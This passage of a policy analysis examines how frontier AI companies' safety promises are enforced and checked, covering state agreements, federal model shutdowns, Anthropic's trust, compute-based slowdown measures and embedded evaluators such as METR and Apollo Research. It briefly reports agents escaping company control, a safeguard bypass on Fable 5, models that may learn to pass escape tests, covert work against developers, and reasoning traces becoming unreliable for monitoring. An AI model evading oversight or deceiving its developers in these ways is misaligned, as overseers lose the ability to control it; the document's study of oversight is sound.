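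The California agreement is weaker on remedies. It sets no fines or damages, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach. The state's best leverage was its power to object to the restructuring, and it has already used that. The agreement lets the safety committee halt a release but doesn't require it to do so in any particular case. The non-profit's board can also give up the special shares its control depends on.

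The state's access is limited too. OpenAI promised "timely information about its operations" before each quarterly meeting, but the agreement doesn't mention access to its models, test results or engineers. In the November lawsuit, Bonta complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. The meetings evidently hadn't given him what he needed either.

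Neither attorney general seems to have sued under these agreements so far. Bonta filed the November case in the court that the agreement names for disputes, but under other laws.

### Federal pressure without a statute

The federal government has held back AI models without a statute written for the purpose. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

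Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it shut down both models for everyone that evening. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other models already had the same capability. An unnamed White House official said the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

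The models returned on 1 July. By then OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for the administration to approve a broad launch. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that this is a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion.

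This was a far larger and faster sanction than any fine under SB 53, but it did not enforce a promise. When the Commerce Department cut off ZTE's American supplies, it could cite a signed settlement that ZTE had broken. Anthropic had made no comparable agreement about Fable 5. Other companies saw what might happen to them if they refused a government request, but they did not learn which conduct would keep them safe.

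The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers export-control law a strained fit, partly because the government rescinded in May 2025 the rule that would have covered model weights. The Cato Institute (2026) worried that companies would constantly have to watch for "creative" enforcement.

The administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it. In early November, officials were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what companies have agreed to or whether they are complying. If officials lost interest, the public might never find out. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided a useful structure on which to build a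 regulatory system but should have been mandatory.

### Anthropic's trust

Companies also try to bind themselves through their own governance. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees were to gain the power to elect a majority of the company's board. Directors who don't owe their seats to investors are supposed to find it easier to put safety before profit.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public showed that the trust elects a majority of the board and that trustees may not directly hold company stock. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

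In 2023 Anthropic said it expected to make most amendments to the trust with the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' share counts towards the supermajority, other investors could not use it to change the trust without the founders. The rule would not, however, prevent the founders and enough of those investors from agreeing to change the trust together.

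Few parties can enforce the trust's terms, too. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman explained that the company itself can enforce them, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public can't enforce them. OpenAI's non-profit has a similar role to the trust, but two attorneys general hold written promises about its powers.

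Even if Anthropic's trust were secure, it would not make any particular promise binding, because its main power is to choose directors. The trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, although the trustees may have agreed with that decision.

### Do penalties make companies promise less?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its promises but lets it decide what to promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising little. Suppose two companies each run 20 safety tests on every model, with a 2% chance of accidentally missing each test. One company promises all 20 tests in its framework, and the other promises only five. The first can expect 0.4 breaches per model and the second 0.1, so the first faces four times the expected fines even though both behave identically.

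There are some signs of this in practice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal ones, and OpenAI published its legal framework three months after the first accusation under SB 53. But the four risks in that framework match those in the EU code, so OpenAI may have written it largely for Europe. Companies have also weakened promises that carried no penalty, as OpenAI did when it added its clause about rivals in April 2025, before SB 53 became law.

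A legal minimum would reduce the incentive to promise less. In Europe, a company has to reduce systemic risks even if it promises less, so it gains little by writing a vague framework. A minimum that applied to every developer would also weaken the argument that being careful only loses a company customers to less careful competitors.

But officials then have to decide how much safety is enough, in a field where even the developers disagree. They may choose badly or fail to keep up with the technology. They may also use the power against companies they dislike, which is one of Conner's main objections to the current federal system. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict dangerous models temporarily, but with public disclosure and court review.

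Legal compulsion is easier to justify for reporting and inspection, because officials can require a company to disclose an escaped model without first agreeing on how safe models should be. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued after the 2026 incidents that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. A company could not avoid these duties by rewriting its framework.

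## Checking whether frontier AI companies keep their commitments

California's attorney general learned only through an investigation that followed a break-in at another company that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Since then, Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has agreed to something similar. These evaluators could find problems before they become news, but how much they can establish depends on which commitment they are checking.

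### What has to be observed

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What requires inside access |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran a test | Whether it published a result | Whether the test happened as described, and on which version of the model |
| A safeguard works | Whether it resists attack in a released model | Whether it works on models that only the company uses |
| Model weights are secure | Almost nothing, unless a theft becomes known | Who can reach the weights, and whether a trial break-in succeeds |
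| The company held a model back | Whether customers can use it | Whether staff or AI agents use it inside the company |
| Development slowed | The dates of new releases | How much computing power goes into building better models |

Public documents are most useful for spotting omissions. Just by reading OpenAI's reports, a reporter noticed that they lacked the risk tiers the company's legal framework calls for. A published test result is weaker evidence that a company kept its promise, because the company reported it itself.

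Outsiders can see that Anthropic has released no new advanced model since it paused general releases on 30 November, but they can't see what its staff are running. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research tests AI models for a living and was seeking a place inside a company when it wrote the paper, but the break-in supports its argument.

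Inside access doesn't help much if the promise is unclear. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could prove false. There is no settled test for whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on such a test may only have learned to pass it. A verifier could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised without learning whether the model was safe, much as PwC certified Facebook's privacy programme.

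Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that the danger from automated AI research was low, partly on the basis of a survey about the use of its models. In May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. No enforcer could have treated this as proof of a breach, because METR was criticizing an argument.

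### Measuring a slowdown

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, looks like a good measure of whether a company has slowed down. Chips and electricity are hard to hide, and lawmakers already use the measure in laws such as SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave strong reasons not to rely on training compute alone. He disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. Better training methods had contributed more to recent progress than additional computing power. Outsiders had also typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so their estimates would have been a poor check on a promise to reduce it.

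A company can keep a promise to cut training compute without slowing down if its methods improve fast enough. Suppose that better methods triple what it gets from each unit of training compute every year (an invented figure). If it halves its compute, it gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as much as before the cut after one year, and 4.5 times as much after two.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to build a dangerous model. Another user replied that the disclosure covered only most of the models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more computing power. The disclosure also suggests that a company could release a leading model below SB 53's threshold without publishing the risk summary the law was meant to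 require.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November, called pretraining loss. It is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss means a better model. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better methods as well as bigger computers.

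Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its model during that stage. Someone would also have to check that the companies had measured their loss on comparable text.

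Tracking how a company divides its compute can still help check a slowdown. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute used for work on more capable models from 66% to 20%, and serving customers then takes 51%.

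Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version of their scheme. It might do some of the work on computers outside its records or classify it as safety research. They estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%.

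They would start by making these reports part of each company's framework under SB 53, then move them into financial disclosures. The second step would probably matter more. Anthropic has filed to go public, and investors can sue a listed company over false statements, whereas only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, but until they do, readers have to rely on the company's own reporting.

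### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

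METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is a change from older terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked the whole of a smaller METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did not block that review or redact any of it.

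The first results under the new terms appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which a company would not normally volunteer about itself.

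This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

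Deeper access may make heavy redaction more likely. The October reviewers had seen only a risk report, while the November team had seen much more material that a competitor would want. Anthropic may have had good reasons for every cut, but outsiders can't tell. A third party that both sides trust, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, could review disputed redactions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

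Gyges wrote before the November reviews, which suggest that these ties have not made METR uncritical. His point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold but can't make Anthropic accept this or act on it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

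| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

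OpenAI (2026) also expects METR to test its monitoring of AI agents again. These are serious questions for competent organisations to investigate, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

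Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They have the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited their work. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

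Conversations with staff are more restricted. If an employee approaches Apollo's team and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

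OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Companies also have a reason for caution. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Still, the rules on conversations probably do more harm than good, because employees are less likely to be frank if their employer hears about them beforehand. OpenAI could restrict what assessors publish without controlling whom they talk to.

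OpenAI announced these terms only nine weeks after Altman's promise became public, while many people were still paying attention. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which only calls for outside auditors, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Nobody had defined "employee-like access", so critics can say that OpenAI fell short but would struggle to prove a breach.

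### How the new arrangements compare with older ones

| | Justice Department monitor | FTC assessor (Facebook's 2020 order) | Microsoft's technical committee | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Usually prosecutors | Facebook, but the FTC can refuse | Each side picks one member, and those two pick the third | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff |
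| Who pays | The company | Facebook | Microsoft | Apparently METR's donors; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Access | Staff and documents, under a work plan | All material information except privileged documents | Source code and staff | Internal tools, much like an employee | Agreed models and records, with limits on talking to staff |
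| Publication | Reports usually stay secret | The FTC has released redacted copies | Both sides report publicly to the judge | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Prosecutors and courts decide | The FTC decides | Code and internal documents stay confidential | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can ask for it, and assessors can explain the effect |
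| Term | Two or three years | Every two years for at least 20 years | Five years, extended to eight and a half | "Ongoing", with no end date announced | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| After a bad finding | Prosecutors can extend the agreement or prosecute | The FTC can seek penalties | The governments can go to the judge | METR can publish it | Transluce's full report goes to a committee that can halt releases |

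The new arrangements handle publication better than most of the old ones did. Readers of the summary from Bristol-Myers Squibb's monitor had no way to know what he had left out. METR and Transluce can report that a company withheld something important, which makes it easier to recognise a suspiciously clean report.

They also avoid PwC's main conflict of interest as an assessor, which was that it could lose a paying client. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, and METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But both still need something from the companies. METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and tokens for running their models. An evaluator that depends on access has some reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides it.

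Anthropic and OpenAI have far more control over their evaluators than Microsoft had over the committee. They can stop inviting an evaluator back, whereas Microsoft could not dismiss the committee, which stayed longer when Microsoft's documents were late. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If the evidence on corporate monitors applies here, a few weeks of scrutiny will probably not change how a company behaves after the evaluators leave.

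The largest difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that a monitor's report goes to someone who can punish the company, while METR's goes to readers. In the model, METR raises the chance that someone notices a breach but adds nothing to L. Its reports will therefore matter most while they still attract attention, or when they give an enforcer evidence. For example, if METR found that Anthropic had ignored its own SB 53 framework, California's attorney general would have initial evidence for a case.

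Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI has one advantage over METR's with Anthropic, which is that Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit. The committee can halt a release but doesn't have to. California's attorney general could ask about the findings at his next quarterly meeting with OpenAI.

### Proposals for independent verifiers

Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggests that AI oversight lacks examiners with this independence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies under a similar arrangement. Federal agencies would first define levels of hazard and the safeguards required at each, much as the government does for nuclear facilities. Companies that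 hid known risks would face penalties.

The proposal would give examiners a standard that the companies did not write, which answers part of Cotra's objection. But agencies would have six months to publish the hazard levels, which seems optimistic because researchers still disagree about how to measure a loss of control.

Regulators with legal authority don't always act on the problems they find. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse concluded that Fed supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. An examiner at an AI company would need deadlines for fixing problems, with a sanction for missing them unless a senior official publicly decided against it.

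Other proposals rely on private verifiers. Miles Brundage and colleagues suggested four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is a short audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would help readers compare audits, because people can use "embedded assessment" for both a six-week pilot and a permanent team, just as they called PwC's reports audits.

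The non-profit Fathom has promoted "independent verification organisations", which a government would license to certify AI companies. Certified companies would get some protection if someone sued them over harm. That protection would give them a reason to submit to checks even after public attention faded. It would also encourage them to look for the most lenient verifier, as Facebook might have done under the FTC's proposed ban on launches. The government would therefore have to inspect the verifiers and withdraw licences from lax ones.

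Evaluators have begun to set standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains that the standard requires evaluators to have a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

In September, OpenAI published its own seven principles for outside assessments, one of which gives a company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but much less sense for a broken promise, because the company may need no time to fix anything and would mainly gain time to prepare its response. Transluce's policy already treats security flaws differently from other problems with a model's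 behaviour.

A regular schedule would also make checks harder to drop. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not anyone released a model. But the companies approved which private information METR could publish, and nothing obliged them to take part again. If they promised in their legal frameworks to repeat the exercise every six months, anyone could easily see if they missed a date.

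### What staff can reveal

Even evaluators with good access can't rely entirely on a company's records. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that the reasoning that models write out had become a less reliable guide to what the models are doing.

Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they know which tests a team skipped and which warnings a manager dismissed. A former Cambridge Analytica employee revealed what Facebook's assessor had missed.

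Several people left AI companies over safety in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

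These resignations drew attention to the companies but gave enforcers little they could act on, because a broken culture does not in itself breach any commitment. An allegation that a company released a model on a certain date without a promised test would be much more useful, but confidentiality agreements cover that kind of detail. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported on it.

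In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies might find it harder to recruit and might make concessions to keep the rest. But people who leave stop learning what happens inside, and those who remain may be less inclined to object. Some employees can speak out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

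SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. The evaluators now working inside AI companies aren't employees either, so the law probably doesn't protect them if a company ends their access after they report a problem.

Staff and evaluators would be more effective together. An employee who suspects that a team skipped a test may not be able to prove it without copying confidential files. An evaluator with access to the records could check in an afternoon, but might not think to look unless someone raised the suspicion. Apollo's terms already let it publish information from an employee if it can confirm the facts independently. OpenAI would only have to let employees approach Apollo without telling the company first.
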